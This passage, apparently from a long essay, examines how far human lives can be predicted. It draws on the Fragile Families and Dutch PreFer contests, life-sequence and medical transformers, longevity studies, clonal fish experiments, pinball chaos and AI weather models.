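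Other poor scores reflect noise in the outcomes. Outcomes that averaged several answers were somewhat more predictable (median 0.06) than the others (0.02), probably because accidents in single answers partly cancel out. Charles's basement term was such an accident, and an average over all his years at high school would have been much closer to the model's prediction.

Cantrell and colleagues state several limits to their findings. They used standard, widely available methods and did not adapt them to particular outcomes. Newer methods might do better, such as models trained first on many other tables of data. The survey covers one generation of children from American cities and is small compared with government registers, although in a Dutch challenge to predict births, a small survey that recorded whether people planned to have children gave better predictions than registers covering the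 whole population. Forecasts over weeks or months, which social services often need, should be easier than forecasts over six years. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models were trained and tested on children of the same generation at the same age. A model in real use has to predict later years, when the patterns may have changed.

### Can anyone know that a life is unpredictable?

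Nautilus' *The Unpredictability of Life* reported the interviews as evidence of "a fundamental limit on our ability to foretell the complexities of life". Lundberg and colleagues more carefully write that a single task does not allow firm conclusions about predictability in general.

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, think that even the careful version invites misunderstanding. They worry that people who read that lives are unpredictable will give up on forecasts that could one day prevent harm. They argue that nobody can say how predictable an outcome is until all reducible error has been removed, and that nobody can tell when that has happened. They write that "life trajectories may be trivial to predict in the future".

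They support this by breaking up the error in a single prediction. Let Y be what really happens and X the facts that a survey recorded. Let T be the perfect set of facts, chosen from everything in the universe and measured without error. The true rule that links T to the outcome is g. A model trained on correct outcomes would learn the rule a, while one trained on the outcomes as people reported them learns the rule b. With the symbols simplified in this way, their equation is

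Y = b(X) + [g(T) − a(T)] + [a(T) − b(T)] + [b(T) − b(X)] + ε

The model's actual prediction is b(X). The first bracket is the error from using an imperfect rule even with perfect data. The second is the error from training on misreported outcomes, as when children misremember their grades. The third is the error from facts that are missing or badly measured. The last term, ε, is chance. Adding the three brackets to b(X) cancels everything except g(T), so the equation reduces to Y = g(T) + ε, and an omniscient predictor would forecast g(T).

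Lundberg and colleagues count both the third bracket and ε as irreducible error. Yan and Rahal separate them, which is necessary for comparing an AI with an omniscient predictor.

Nobody can observe the terms separately. Charles's result was 1.40 points below the prediction for him. If he reported his grades correctly, the three brackets and ε must add up to −1.40. Perhaps nearly all of that belongs in the third bracket, because a fuller record of his family would have shown that he was likely to end up in the basement with his games, or perhaps most of it is chance. The survey data would be the same either way. For the same reason, a median R² of 0.03 is compatible with an omniscient predictor scoring 1, 0.5, or not much more than 0.03.

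Yan and Rahal are right, then, that surveys cannot reveal the ceiling on prediction. But the same uncertainty applies to the claim that the ceiling is high. The equation gives no reason to think that the third bracket is large and ε small, and Yan and Rahal accept that some outcomes may be partly random, that some data may be impossible to collect, and that chance probably matters more the further ahead one looks. They also set too strict a standard when they say that predictability can only be asserted once all reducible error is gone. Many physicists believe that radioactive decay is random because a very well-tested theory implies it, without having measured everything in the universe. A good theory of how lives unfold could support a similar conclusion, although no such theory exists yet.

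These studies provide quite a lot of evidence that lives are irreducibly complex in the sense that no short list of facts about a child is enough to predict most of what matters. Hundreds of researchers failed to find such a list among 12,942 variables, and the interviewers could not think of a few questions that would have completed it. This evidence comes from one survey of a few thousand families, and a larger one might reveal patterns that this one was too small to show. The studies provide no evidence either way on whether lives are irreducibly complex in a stronger sense, unpredictable because of chance even to a being that knew every present fact.

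This fits Sunstein's view that the obstacle is missing data, but some of those data would have been hard to collect. A longer questionnaire would probably have picked up Hennessey's fights with her mother. To learn about Lola's neighbour and another child's landlord, researchers would have had to record a good deal about everyone who might come to matter to a child. Even that would not have been enough for Bella, unless something about her father at the time already pointed to his death.

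## Whether larger datasets and language models predict lives better

The teams in the Fragile Families Challenge may have predicted poorly mainly because 2,121 families were too few to learn the rule from, so premise 3 failed. To address this, some researchers have since used government records on millions of people, and others have used language models, which bring knowledge from the text they were first trained on.

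### More people or more facts

"More data" can mean more people, more facts about each person, or both. Adding people to the dataset reduces only the learning error, whereas adding facts can reduce the irreducible error but also gives the model more to learn.

An invented example shows how much the number of people can matter. Suppose that a thousand unrelated facts about a person each account for 0.05% of the variation in some outcome. Together they account for half of it, so an ideal forecaster who knew them all would have an R² of 0.5. An ordinary regression has to estimate the thousand effects from n people, and its expected R² on new cases is roughly

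R² = 1 − 0.5 × [1 + 1,000/(n − 1,000)]

This gives 0.05 for 2,121 people, 0.44 for 10,000, 0.49 for 100,000 and 0.50 for four million. If children's lives worked like this, having too few families could explain most of the poor results in the Challenge, and a large enough register would fix that problem.

When n is much larger than the number of facts in use, another fact is worth adding only if it accounts for more than about 1/n of the remaining variation. Facts that apply to very few people often account for less than that. Cantrell and colleagues removed such facts before predicting their 484 outcomes, because the models kept finding accidental correlations in them.

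The example optimistically assumes that the effects simply add up. If the effect of each fact depends on all the others, the number of combinations to learn about doubles with each added yes-or-no fact. A sample of 2,121 families then has only about one family for each combination of 11 facts, and a sample of four million people, nearly two thousand times larger, has only about one person for each combination of 22.

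Real lives probably lie between these extremes. Lundberg and colleagues conclude that a model with many variables needs either a vast number of cases or vast expert knowledge from outside the data, and they see no evidence that experts have such knowledge about how people's lives unfold. They also warn that the facts in government and company records, which have the most cases, may be less useful than those in surveys.

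### A contest to predict births

The best test so far of how well lives can be predicted from millions of cases is a Dutch contest called PreFer, short for Predicting Fertility in the Netherlands. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Participants had to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023, using information from 2020 or earlier. A birth is a good outcome to predict because there is little doubt about whether it happened, whereas the Challenge relied on teenagers to report their own grades.

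In the first part of the contest, 147 researchers in 41 teams submitted 69 working models based on the LISS panel, a survey that has questioned a representative sample of Dutch households since 2007 about their health, work, relationships, values and other topics. The teams had more than 30,000 variables but knew the outcomes of only 987 people in the age group. The organisers tested the models on another 395 people.

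For the second part, 12 teams worked with the Dutch population registers and submitted 11 models. The teams could train their models on data from about four million people, and the organisers tested the models on more than a million others. The registers cover income, education, jobs, benefits, addresses and partners, and link each person to relatives, neighbours, colleagues and classmates. The organisers left out medical treatments and healthcare costs because they considered them too sensitive.

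The models had to answer yes or no for each person. Precision is the share of the "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the people who had a child for whom the model answered "yes". The contest ranked models by a score called F1, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that makes no mistakes has an F1 score of 1. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model cannot do well by picking out only a few obvious cases or by answering "yes" for everyone.

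The best register model had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.64, which give an F1 of 0.59. In a typical group of 1,000 people from the registers, 150 had a child. The model would predict a child for about 175 people, be right about 96 of them, and miss the other 54 parents. Its overall accuracy was 87%, compared with 85% for predicting that nobody would have a child.

The best survey model had a precision of 0.91 and a recall of 0.66, for an F1 of 0.76. Its "yes" answers were far more reliable, but it still missed a third of the people who had a child. Only about 88 people in the test group had a child, so the F1 score is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.83.

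Both models also had a higher R² than any result in the Fragile Families Challenge, at 0.35 for the register model and 0.53 for the survey model. But they predicted only three years ahead, compared with six in the Challenge, and some of the women were already pregnant at the start. The register model's recall was highest for births early in 2021 and fell most steeply over the first few months.

Sivak and colleagues report that the best models had about three times the F1 of a simple regression on age, gender, education, partnership and existing children. This comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the regression predicted a birth only when the estimated chance was above 50%, whereas the winning register team chose the cut-off that gave the highest F1. With the registers, the regression's F1 was 0.19, lower than the 0.26 from predicting a birth for everyone. R², which doesn't depend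 on a cut-off, rose from 0.15 to 0.35.

### A thousand people's answers and four million records

The survey model's higher F1 is partly due to who was in the test. In the survey, 22% of people had a child, compared with 15% in the registers. The organisers could count births reported by people who later dropped out of the panel, but they had to exclude many dropouts with no reported birth because they couldn't be sure those people had remained childless until the end of 2023.

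A higher base rate makes precision easier to achieve. If 22% of people in the registers had a child instead of 15%, the register model's F1 would rise from 0.59 to about 0.65 with the same recall and rate of false alarms. Sivak and colleagues therefore filled in missing survey outcomes from the registers and retrained the survey model. Its F1 fell to 0.68, and then to 0.63 when they also reduced the share of births in the test group to match the registers.

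They also tested both models on the same people from the survey. The register model had a Brier score of 0.12 and the survey model had 0.09, where lower is better. The comparison may slightly favour the survey model, because it was trained on other members of the same panel. But the register model was trained on about four million people and the retrained survey model on 1,688, so the register model should have had a large advantage if the number of cases mattered most.

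The survey's main strength was that it asked people about their plans. Two questions covered whether they thought they would have more children and how soon they hoped to have the next one. A regression using only these answers, sorted into nine categories, had an F1 of 0.64 and an R² of 0.38. Only 38% of the submitted models had a higher F1. On the survey's test group, that R² corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.11, so the answers of about a thousand people to two questions were roughly as useful as the records of four million people.

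Sivak and colleagues retrained two survey models without the questions about plans. The best model's score fell from 0.76 to 0.65, and the score of another, which could use any of the variables from 2017 to 2020, fell from 0.71 to 0.54. Presumably people know things about their relationships, finances and wishes that neither the rest of the survey nor the registers record, and their plans sum these up. Sunstein said this kind of information was inside people's heads when he discussed the 2008 election. For births, researchers could get much of it by asking people.

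### Where extra cases stop helping

Sivak and colleagues retrained the winning model on random samples of different sizes to find out how much the size of the registers mattered. With a sample as small as the survey's, the model's F1 score was 0.50. The score improved as the sample grew, but the gains were marginal beyond about 100,000 people, even though the full training set was forty times larger. The survey model's gains also shrank after about 1,000 people.

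The obvious explanation is that the model had learned nearly everything it could from the registers. In the invented example with a thousand facts, R² also stops improving at about 100,000 people, once the regression has learned each separate effect. If so, premise 3 is close to true for births, given the facts in the registers, and most of the remaining error comes from missing facts or chance.

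The curve alone can't show that the model had little left to learn, because a very complicated rule could produce a similar curve. If births depended on intricate combinations of facts, each doubling of the sample would support only one more yes-or-no question, and the curve might look flat while much remained to be learned.

Other results favour the simpler reading. Teams with very different methods got similar scores, and combining their models did not help. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. But information about people's plans, a new kind of fact, improved the survey forecasts a good deal. Still, Sivak and colleagues drew the curve for only one model, which used about 100 variables, and they accept that other methods or a richer set of facts might benefit more from a larger sample.

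One of their experiments gives weak evidence that a very large sample can help. When they added the register model's forecast to the survey model as a variable, the survey model's F1 score rose from 0.63 to 0.68. They then repeated this with register models that used only facts also found in the survey. Forecasts from a model trained on 500,000 people did not improve the score, but forecasts from one trained on about four million raised it to 0.65. The tests used only a few hundred people, so a difference of 0.02 may be luck.

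The winning models in both parts of the contest were gradient-boosted trees. These combine many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and have long been a standard choice for data in tables. Two register teams tried newer methods. One trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, on about 19 million sequences of life events written in a symbolic code. The other took Llama 3.1, a language model already trained on internet text, and trained it further on "books of life", short biographies made from the registers.

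Both had an F1 of 0.57, just below the winner's 0.59. The second result overstates what the language model could do on its own, because each biography included a forecast from a tree model. The team reported that the language model's score came mainly from that forecast, and that a version without it did worse. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that their language model could beat a simple demographic benchmark using the biographies alone, and that adding a tree model's predictions improved it.

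A stronger language model that could read each person's whole record might do better, though the records would still leave out people's plans. The contest closed in October 2024, and this version of Llama had eight billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), which was small even then. Limits on memory and computing time inside the secure system also forced the team to cut each person's record to about three pages.

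### A ceiling made from biology

An F1 of 0.76 might be close to the best possible, if births depend heavily on luck, or it might be far below it. Sivak and colleagues tried to find out with a simulation:

1. They took the ages, partnerships and plans of 1,231 real women in the survey and drew from them at random to create an artificial population.
2. They assumed that everyone who had a partner and wanted a child within three years started trying at once and never stopped.
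3. They gave each simulated woman a monthly chance of conceiving, drawn at random from published research. It declined with age until she became sterile, at an age also drawn at random.
4. They let chance decide whether she conceived in a given month and whether the pregnancy led to a live birth.
5. They added some births from contraceptive failure, assigned at random to women who had a partner but did not plan to have a child.
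6. They trained a regression to predict the simulated births from age, partnership and plans, and calculated its F1 on simulated people it had not seen.

The regression includes every factor that systematically affects the outcome in this artificial world, so nearly all of its errors come from the randomness the researchers put in. Its F1 is their estimate of the predictive ceiling.

If 1% of births came from contraceptive failure, the ceiling was 0.94 in a simulation the size of the survey and 0.96 in one with 500,000 people. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned. If all of these came from contraceptive failure, the ceilings fell to 0.86 and 0.88, because the regression could not predict those births.

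Luck matters so little in the low estimate partly because three years is a long time. A child born by the end of 2023 must have been conceived in roughly the first 27 months. A woman with a 20% chance of conceiving each month has only a 0.2% chance of not conceiving in that time. If her monthly chance is 5%, the chance of not conceiving is 25%. Luck may largely determine when the first woman gives birth, but not whether she does so within three years. For the second woman, luck greatly affects both.

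The best survey model was well below the ceiling. To reach it without losing precision, the model would have had to raise its recall from 66% to between 83% and 99%, but the teams had raised recall by only eight percentage points over all the rounds of the contest. The register model was even further below, but part of its gap was unavoidable because the simulated ceiling assumes that the forecaster knows people's plans, which the registers don't contain.

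Sivak and colleagues caution that the ceiling could be too high or too low. Some of what they treated as luck may have causes that someone could record. Genes and pollution, for example, may affect a woman's chance of conceiving and of carrying a pregnancy to term. An omniscient predictor would also know the condition of each egg and embryo, so its ceiling could be higher. They think data this detailed will probably never be available, so much of this variation would be impossible to predict in practice even if it is not due to chance.

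On the other hand, the simulated people are much more predictable than real ones. They never change their minds, separate or take a break from trying. In the survey, 12 of 337 partnered women who did not expect another child had one within three years, and people who hoped for a child in three years' time were much less likely to have had one by then than people who hoped for one sooner. The simulation also leaves out chance events in people's jobs, health and relationships that affect whether they have children. So an AI with better data than the teams had could still fall well short of 0.86.

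### Models that read a life as a sequence

Other researchers have had more encouraging results by treating a life as something like a text, in which the order of events matters. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (preprint 2023, journal version 2024) introduced a transformer called life2vec. Life2vec's developers turned each entry in the Danish registers, which cover about six million people, into something like a sentence, according to *Processing a life like a language helps predict future personal events*, from SODAS, the social data science centre at the University of Copenhagen.

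*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) describes the best-known test, in which life2vec predicted whether people aged 30 to 55 would survive the four years from the start of 2016. The task is hard because few people die at that age. According to SODAS, life2vec did 17% better than other advanced algorithms. That figure only compares algorithms, so it doesn't show how close any of them came to perfect prediction. The PreFer transformer used a similar approach and did not beat the tree models.

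*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a later model, Delphi-2M, trained on the medical histories of 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers. For each person, it estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases, and of death, at any age. The usual measure of its success is the AUC, the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a person who gets a disease than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Delphi-2M averaged 0.76 when comparing people of the same sex and similar age, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead.

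This is useful to a health service, and for most diseases the model matched or beat tools built for that disease alone. But a model can rank people by risk quite well and still be unable to identify the ones who will fall ill. Suppose that 100 people in 10,000 will get a disease, and that the risk scores of those who will get it and those who won't follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.76, a doctor who selected roughly the tenth of people with the highest scores would find about 39 of the 100, along with about 990 people who would not get the disease.

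Shmatko and colleagues also had the model simulate one possible future for each of more than 60,000 people from the age of 60. In the first year, 17% of the simulated diagnoses were correct, compared with 12–13% for simulations based only on age and sex. After twenty years, less than 14% were correct. A random draw from the right probabilities will often be wrong, so this test understates the model's predictive ability. The researchers still describe its predictions as "strongly influenced by statistical chance".

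Some of the errors have more ordinary causes. Delphi-2M, which used long medical histories, predicted diabetes less accurately than a single blood test that doctors already use. It also learned quirks of its data, such as predicting much higher rates of blood poisoning for anyone with other hospital records, partly because the Biobank lacked hospital records for some people. When the researchers applied the model unchanged to 1.9 million Danes, its average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on British data. Most of what it had learned held in another country, which gives some support to premise 3.

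### What a language model adds

Lundberg and colleagues wrote that a model with too few cases would need knowledge from outside the data. A language model may have some, since it has been trained on a great deal of text about schools, careers, marriages and illnesses before it is given any survey records. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) used this knowledge by writing out the lives of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey as plain-language lists of events, then training a language model with 24 billion parameters on them.

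In the main test, the language model received a person's records up to a random point in their life and predicted the next recorded event and the person's age when it happened. It got the type of event right 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than a tree model (58.2%). It got both the event and the age right 35.3% of the time, more than twice as often as the tree model (15.0%).

A transformer trained only on the German data predicted the right event 50.4% of the time, less often than a simple regression (52.9%). This suggests that the language model's training on other text made up for a shortage of cases, although it was also a different model from the transformer and probably much larger. The language model's advantage was greatest for rare but important events. When the next event was death, it predicted this 29.8% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the tree model. When it failed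 to predict a death, it usually predicted a new diagnosis instead, which is a reasonable mistake.

An accuracy of 61.6% is not necessarily better than an R² of 0.19 for children's grades, because the two numbers measure different things. If 60% of all next events were job changes, a model that always predicted "job change" would be 60% accurate without distinguishing between people. Predicting the average for everyone also fails to distinguish between people, and it has an R² of zero. Accuracy also depends only on which outcome the model rates most likely, whereas R² on a yes-or-no outcome depends on the predicted probabilities.

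The prediction tasks also differ. LifeSentence predicted whatever event came next, and some events nearly determine the next one. For example, the start of military service is nearly always followed by its end. In Fragile Families, the task was to predict one particular outcome six years later, whether or not anything in the child's life led up to it. When Liu and colleagues gave LifeSentence a type of event and had it predict when the event would happen, the average error was 4.2 years.

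Even on a single task, different measures can give different impressions. The best survey model and the best register model in PreFer both had an AUC of 0.89, but their F1 scores were 0.76 and 0.59. A fairer test compares a model with a simpler one on the same task and measure, as each row of this table does.

| Task | Measure | Best or newest model | Simpler forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth within three years, from registers | R² | 0.35 | 0.15 (basic demographic facts) |
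| Birth within three years, from the survey | R² | 0.53 | 0.38 (stated plans) |
| Diagnoses in the first year after age 60 | Share correct | 17% | 12–13% (age and sex) |
| Next life event | Share correct | 61.6% | 58.2% (tree model) |
| Next life event and age | Share correct | 35.3% | 15.0% (tree model) |

By this standard the sequence models have made progress, especially with timing. LifeSentence made about 8% fewer errors than the tree model in predicting the next event, and about 24% fewer when the age also had to be right. Nobody has yet shown a comparable gain on the outcomes that models using survey data predicted badly, such as a child's grades six years later.

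### Predicting how long people live

Delphi-2M had an AUC of 0.97 for predicting death as the next event in a medical record. Such a death often follows a grave diagnosis. In one patient's case, a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer raised the model's estimated death rate almost ten-thousandfold. Predicting death after such a diagnosis takes much less foresight than predicting it decades earlier, so the score doesn't show that researchers can already predict lifespans.

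*The limits of predicting individual-level longevity* (Badolato, Decter-Frain and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 statistical and machine-learning models on the harder task of predicting individual lifespans, using more than 150 facts from a long-running survey of older Americans. The machine-learning models did no better than the traditional ones. According to a summary from the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, *Individual-Level Mortality Predictions* (2026), the models were fairly good at separating people at higher and lower risk but left most of the differences between individual lifespans unexplained. They were less accurate for men, for Black Americans and for people with little education.

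N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?*, an article in a population research magazine, concludes that "mortality is simply a highly stochastic process", or one governed largely by chance. That may be true, but poor forecasts can't establish it for lifespans any more than for grades, because a fatal illness may develop for years in an artery that nobody scanned. Researchers would have to study the processes that produce these outcomes to find out how much real chance is involved.

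## Chance, chaos and limits on computation

Lifespans, grades and births might be hard to predict because of real chance, chaos or computational irreducibility. Chaos is the rapid growth of tiny differences in a system's starting state into large differences later. A process is computationally irreducible, in the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term, if nobody can find its result without running through every step. Only chance limits an omniscient predictor. The three also cast doubt on different premises, although people often treat them as one idea.

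| | Premise it threatens | Does it limit the omniscient predictor? | Does it limit an AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 1: present facts fix the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Chaos | 2: someone can record those facts | No, because it knows the starting state exactly | Yes |
| Computational irreducibility | 4: the system can compute the answer in time | No, because by definition it can draw every consequence | Yes, unless its computer outruns the process |

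In practice chance and chaos can be hard to separate, because chaos can magnify chance events too small to matter on their own.

### Quantum chance

The best evidence against premise 1 comes from quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. Its equations usually give only the probability that a measurement will have a certain result. They also limit how sharply an object can have both a position and a momentum (its mass times its velocity). Heisenberg's uncertainty principle is

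Δx · Δp ≥ ħ/2

where Δx and Δp are the spreads in position and momentum, and ħ is a constant of about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. On the textbook interpretation, better instruments would not help. A particle has no exact position and momentum for anyone to know, so Laplace's intellect could not begin its calculation with them.

Physicists disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics, and this affects whether an AI could match an omniscient predictor. In David Bohm's version of the theory, every particle has an exact position, and these positions determine what happens next. Nobody inside the world can learn them well enough to improve on the usual probabilities, so an omniscient predictor would always be right, while an AI would sometimes be wrong. On Hugh Everett's interpretation, every possible result occurs, each in its own branch of the world, and no further fact settles which one an observer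 will see. The omniscient predictor then has no advantage over an AI that knows the probabilities, just as on the textbook view. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calls predicting which result one will see an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem, even for a superintelligence.

Quantum chance usually averages out in anything as large as a person, but not always. When an atom of the radioactive gas radon decays in someone's lung, the radiation can damage the DNA of a single cell, and that cell may grow into a tumour years later. If the atom had decayed an hour later, the person might have breathed it out first. Some of the variation in human lifespans is therefore probably due to real chance, although this example doesn't show how much.

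### Clones raised alike

Biologists have looked for chance in development by removing the obvious causes of differences between animals. The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, suits this purpose because its young are clones of the mother. They also need no parental care, so researchers can separate them at birth.

In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017), Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf raised newborn clones under three conditions. Some fish lived alone from birth, behind sponge walls that let water through but hid their neighbours. The others lived in groups of four for their first 7 or 28 days, then moved to their own compartments. At seven weeks, the researchers tested each of the 94 surviving fish four times, on different days, measuring how far it swam in an open tank in five minutes.

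If genes and environment explained all lasting differences in behaviour, the isolated clones should have behaved much alike. The researchers measured repeatability, the share of the variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals rather than from day-to-day changes in each fish. It was 0.35 for both the isolated fish and those with a week of company, and 0.29 for those with four weeks. Repeatability averages 0.37 across many studies of ordinary animals. The researchers concluded that individuality might be an inevitable and potentially unpredictable outcome of development. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported that they had matched body sizes to the wrong fish, but correcting this did not change the main findings.

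A later experiment found these differences on the first day of life. Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, photographed 26 isolated clones every three seconds during the day for their first ten weeks. The repeatability of swimming speed was 0.65 on the first day. The differences widened with age, and a fish's speed in its first week predicted its speed in its tenth. Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, counted 2,522 offspring in 152 broods over 280 days and found that some clonal mothers consistently had larger broods, or larger young, than others.

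Some of this variation had a cause that the early experiments missed, so chance does not explain all of it. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, tracked 107 clones of 13 mothers for four weeks. The identity of a fish's mother accounted for 66% of the variation in swimming speed, although the mothers were themselves clones that had grown up in similar conditions. That figure is uncertain because there were so few mothers, and its 95% interval runs from 37% to 89%. Laskowski and colleagues had found no evidence of such an effect among eight mothers. Nobody knows what the mothers passed on, but it was not their behaviour, since a mother's own swimming speed did not predict her offspring's.

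In the same study, however, differences between mothers accounted for only 2% of the variation in how much time the fish spent near a shelter, while lasting differences between individuals accounted for 27%. These individual differences could be due to chance or to another cause nobody has found yet.

Crickets fit the pattern in the fish less well. Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026), in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, compared 50 crickets from a genetically varied population with 188 from five lines so inbred that the members of each were almost genetically identical. Repeatability was 0.41 in the varied population and 0.15 in the inbred lines, three of which showed almost no lasting differences between individuals. Although the researchers had collected the data for other purposes and tested the lines at different times of year, the result suggests that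 the fish may be a special case.

Other traits vary among genetically identical animals. The 2024 review *What makes each of us unique?* describes experiments in which Klaus Gärtner split early embryos in two and placed the halves in different surrogate mothers. Genes and shared environment left 70–80% of the variation in body weight unexplained, which the review attributes to randomness in development.

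"Unexplained" is a safer word than "random" here. In *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, a 2025 study of genetically identical fruit flies, the researchers say they don't know why the flies prefer different smells. They suggest causes ranging from the jostling of molecules to the exact level of the food in the container. An omniscient predictor would know the food level, and a careful experimenter could measure it. Similarly, the fish in Bierbach's experiment may have differed in what they ate, the chemicals they smelled in the water, or the temperature, which the researchers kept constant only to within 1°C.

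If the cause is the jostling of molecules, the omniscient predictor might be limited too. Molecules in a cell collide constantly, and each collision magnifies any uncertainty about their paths, so quantum uncertainty probably affects those paths very quickly. But this would matter to behaviour only if a few molecules could change how the brain develops. These experiments are strong evidence that genes and a well-controlled environment do not determine an animal's behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the complete state of the world at its birth does not determine it.

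### Twelve bounces

Heninger's pinball example shows how quickly collisions magnify uncertainty. It belongs to the case that Heninger and Johnson make against superintelligent prediction, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything that obeys the laws of physics starts a forecast with some error, because instruments have finite precision, computers round numbers, theories are approximate, and outside forces intrude.
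2. In a chaotic system, the error grows exponentially.
3. Greater precision therefore extends the forecast only a little, since each equal extension requires dividing the initial error by the same factor again.
4. Heat and quantum effects stop the initial error from shrinking to zero, so beyond some point no amount of intelligence can predict the details.

Heninger simplifies the pinball table to three round disks at the corners of a triangle, with no friction and no slope. Each disk has radius R, and the gaps between them have length L. The ball is a point that travels in straight lines and bounces off the disks perfectly.

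Suppose that the ball's path would miss the centre of a disk by a distance b if it went straight on. It hits the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to one side, hits at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ). Because a ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, the two paths then differ in direction by 2dθ. By the time the balls reach the next disk, at least a distance L away, the gap between them is at least

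2L · dθ = (2L/R) · db/cos θ ≥ (2L/R) · db

With disks of radius 2 centimetres and gaps of 5 centimetres, the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, enough to turn a hit on the middle of a disk into a complete miss.

If δ is the initial error, the number of bounces before the error reaches one centimetre is at most

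N = log(1 cm/δ) / log 5

Measuring ten times more precisely adds log 10/log 5, or about 1.4 bounces, however good the measurement already was.

| Initial error in position | Bounces until the error reaches 1 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.4 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 5.7 |
| Width of an atom | 11.4 |
| Quantum limit for an 80-gram ball (about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ m) | 22 |

The last row corrects Heninger's claim that Heisenberg's principle rules out placing the ball more precisely than an atom's width. The principle limits position and momentum together, and a heavy object can have both a very precise position and a very precise velocity. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre a second, the best compromise between the two gives an error of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres. The width of an atom is a more sensible limit for a real machine because the surfaces of the disks are made of vibrating atoms.

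The correction shows when chaos would give an omniscient predictor an advantage. For about the first 11 bounces, an AI with atom-scale measurements could match it. For roughly the next ten, only the omniscient predictor would still know where the ball was going, because only it would know what every atom in the disks was doing. After about 22 bounces, on the textbook interpretation of quantum mechanics, both could give only probabilities, and an AI that knew how the ball behaves on average would again predict as well as the omniscient predictor.

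### How far ahead AI can forecast the weather

People have tried harder to predict the atmosphere than any other chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson wrote in 2023 that after about ten days, simulations of it give worse forecasts than historical averages for the place and season.

Older weather forecasting systems solve equations for the motion of air and water, whereas Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a neural network that learned from decades of past weather. According to *GraphCast* (2022), the model produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and beat the most accurate conventional system of its type on 90% of 1,380 measures. That is progress on premises 3 and 4, but it gives little evidence of how far ahead anyone could forecast with better measurements.

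The traditional estimate is that weather can be forecast about two weeks ahead. If errors double every day, measurements ten times as precise would add only 3.3 days. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz suggested in 1969 that precision might help even less, because small errors grow faster than large ones. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from weather patterns 500 kilometres across to patterns twice that size, and each earlier doubling took half as long as the next. Even the tiniest error would then reach the 1,000-kilometre scale within eight days. Each improvement in measurement would add less time than the last, and the total could never exceed those eight days.

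Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the two-week limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast from the best available reconstruction of the atmosphere at a given moment and compared its forecast with the weather that followed. They then calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, and repeated the process over longer and longer periods. The final changes were about as large as the typical errors in such reconstructions.

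Adjusting the starting states for 732 starting times in 2020 reduced the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 of these cases, adjusted over 32 days, the forecasts retained some skill for 33 days and met a common standard of usefulness for 27.5 days.

Finding the right starting state required knowing the later weather, so these were not real forecasts. They suggest that a forecaster who had that starting state in advance could have predicted at least the large weather systems a month ahead. GraphCast's grid in this study was too coarse to show individual storms.

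Even that conclusion is uncertain, because the adjustments may have compensated for errors in GraphCast rather than in the measurements. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error on the fourth day fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting state alone and made small changes to GraphCast's internal weights. This improved the forecasts about as much as adjusting the starting state had. They then adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average gains from 64% to 10%, which suggests that much of the original adjustment to the starting state had been compensating for errors in GraphCast.

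AI weather models may also be a poor test of the two-week limit on forecasts. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports tests of four recent ones. Errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, which causes the limit. Vonich and Hakim had already noticed that GraphCast lacks this rapid growth. They suggest that small-scale errors may have less effect on large weather systems than meteorologists thought. As they point out, their adjusted forecasts matched the real atmosphere and not just another simulation, but only after they had fitted each starting state to the weather that followed.

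The two-week limit therefore looks less secure, but nobody has yet shown how to beat it by this method without knowing the future. Vonich and Hakim leave open whether forecasters could identify such starting states in real time.

### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour inherently unpredictable. The evidence they collected for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, is mixed. According to the project's *Chaos in Humans* (2023), single neurons, small networks of neurons and sense organs can all behave either chaotically or regularly.

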